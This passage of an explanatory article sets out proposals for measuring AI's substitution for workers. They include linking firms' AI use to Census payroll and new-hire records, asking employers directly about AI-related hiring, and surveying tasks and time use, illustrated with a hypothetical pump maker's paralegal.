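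AI companies could provide the same information much sooner. Goldschlag suggests that they share customer records with statistical agencies, and that the agencies match these to their confidential records on each firm's employees. The Census Bureau, which already matches firms to public patent records in this way, could then publish how employment had changed at firms that bought a lot of AI, for example, without naming them. Unlike the fortnightly survey, this would measure how heavily firms use AI.

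Companies may be reluctant to take part. Their customer lists are commercially valuable, and many customers would not want a government agency to know what they use AI for. Spending records would probably be easier to share than records of what people ask the models to do.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish summaries of how people use their models. Goldschlag proposes a common method so that different AI companies would count the same tasks as automated. But the companies often don't know which industry a customer belongs to, and they can stop publishing at any time. They also can't see how the pump maker uses a model that it downloads and runs on its own computers.

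#### Who has stopped hiring

The most promising proposal for detecting in-house AI substitution is probably to link firms' answers about AI with their payroll tax records, which wouldn't require them to fill in another form. If the pump maker told the Census Bureau that it used AI, and its payroll records showed that it had stopped hiring in the same year, researchers could compare it with similar firms that didn't use AI. The work itself would still have no value in the accounts, but the missing hires would be easier to connect with AI.

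Adding occupations to the payroll records would make the comparison much more informative, because researchers could see whether a firm had stopped hiring paralegals in particular. Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from tax returns, which Census Bureau research has shown how to do on a large scale, or having employers report them, as Washington State now requires. Getting every state to use the same reporting system would be difficult.

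The nine-month delay could also shrink. Employers have to report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and the states send these reports to a national directory at least twice a month. If the Census Bureau could combine the directory with its own records, it could see a fall in hiring within weeks. In the scenario for 2027, it might find by spring that firms using AI had stopped replacing support staff who left, while other firms had not. The two groups could still differ in other ways, so this would be strong evidence only if they had hired at similar rates beforehand.

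Confidentiality would limit what the bureau could publish. It already withholds about 28 percent of the state-level results from its fortnightly survey, partly because so few firms answer. Splitting payroll data by industry, state, occupation and AI use would produce many groups of only a few firms. Approved researchers can study the individual records in secure data centres, but that takes longer.

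Asking employers directly would reveal automation sooner. In a March 2026 letter, senators from both parties urged statistical agencies to find out how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to firms' use of AI. Goldschlag suggests adding similar questions to the monthly survey of hires, at least for the next few years, while managers can still tell which changes were due to AI.

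#### Measuring the work itself

None of these proposals would measure how much work AI does. Coyle and Poquiz therefore recommend asking people which tasks they do, how long each one takes and what technology they use. In the pump maker's case, such a survey might show the paralegal's drafting time falling from 20 hours a week to 5, even if the company's sales, payroll and spending stayed the same.

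A survey of how workers spend their time would miss a task that AI had taken over completely, such as contract review after the paralegal left, because no worker would report spending time on it. Statisticians would also have to ask firms how many contracts they review and how long each review takes. Coyle and Poquiz suggest firm-level measures of this kind, along with audits of how work moves through a company.

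Statisticians could ask a small sample of firms each year about a few tasks that most firms need, such as processing invoices, answering customers and reviewing contracts. This would be less expensive, and less tedious for firms to answer, than a regular survey of every task in every firm. The survey could record how many of each task a firm completes, how many hours its staff spend on them, and how much it pays outside suppliers to do them. If a firm reviewed the same number of contracts while both the hours and the payments fell, something else must be doing the work. Asking whether the firm uses AI for that task would usually be enough to identify it.
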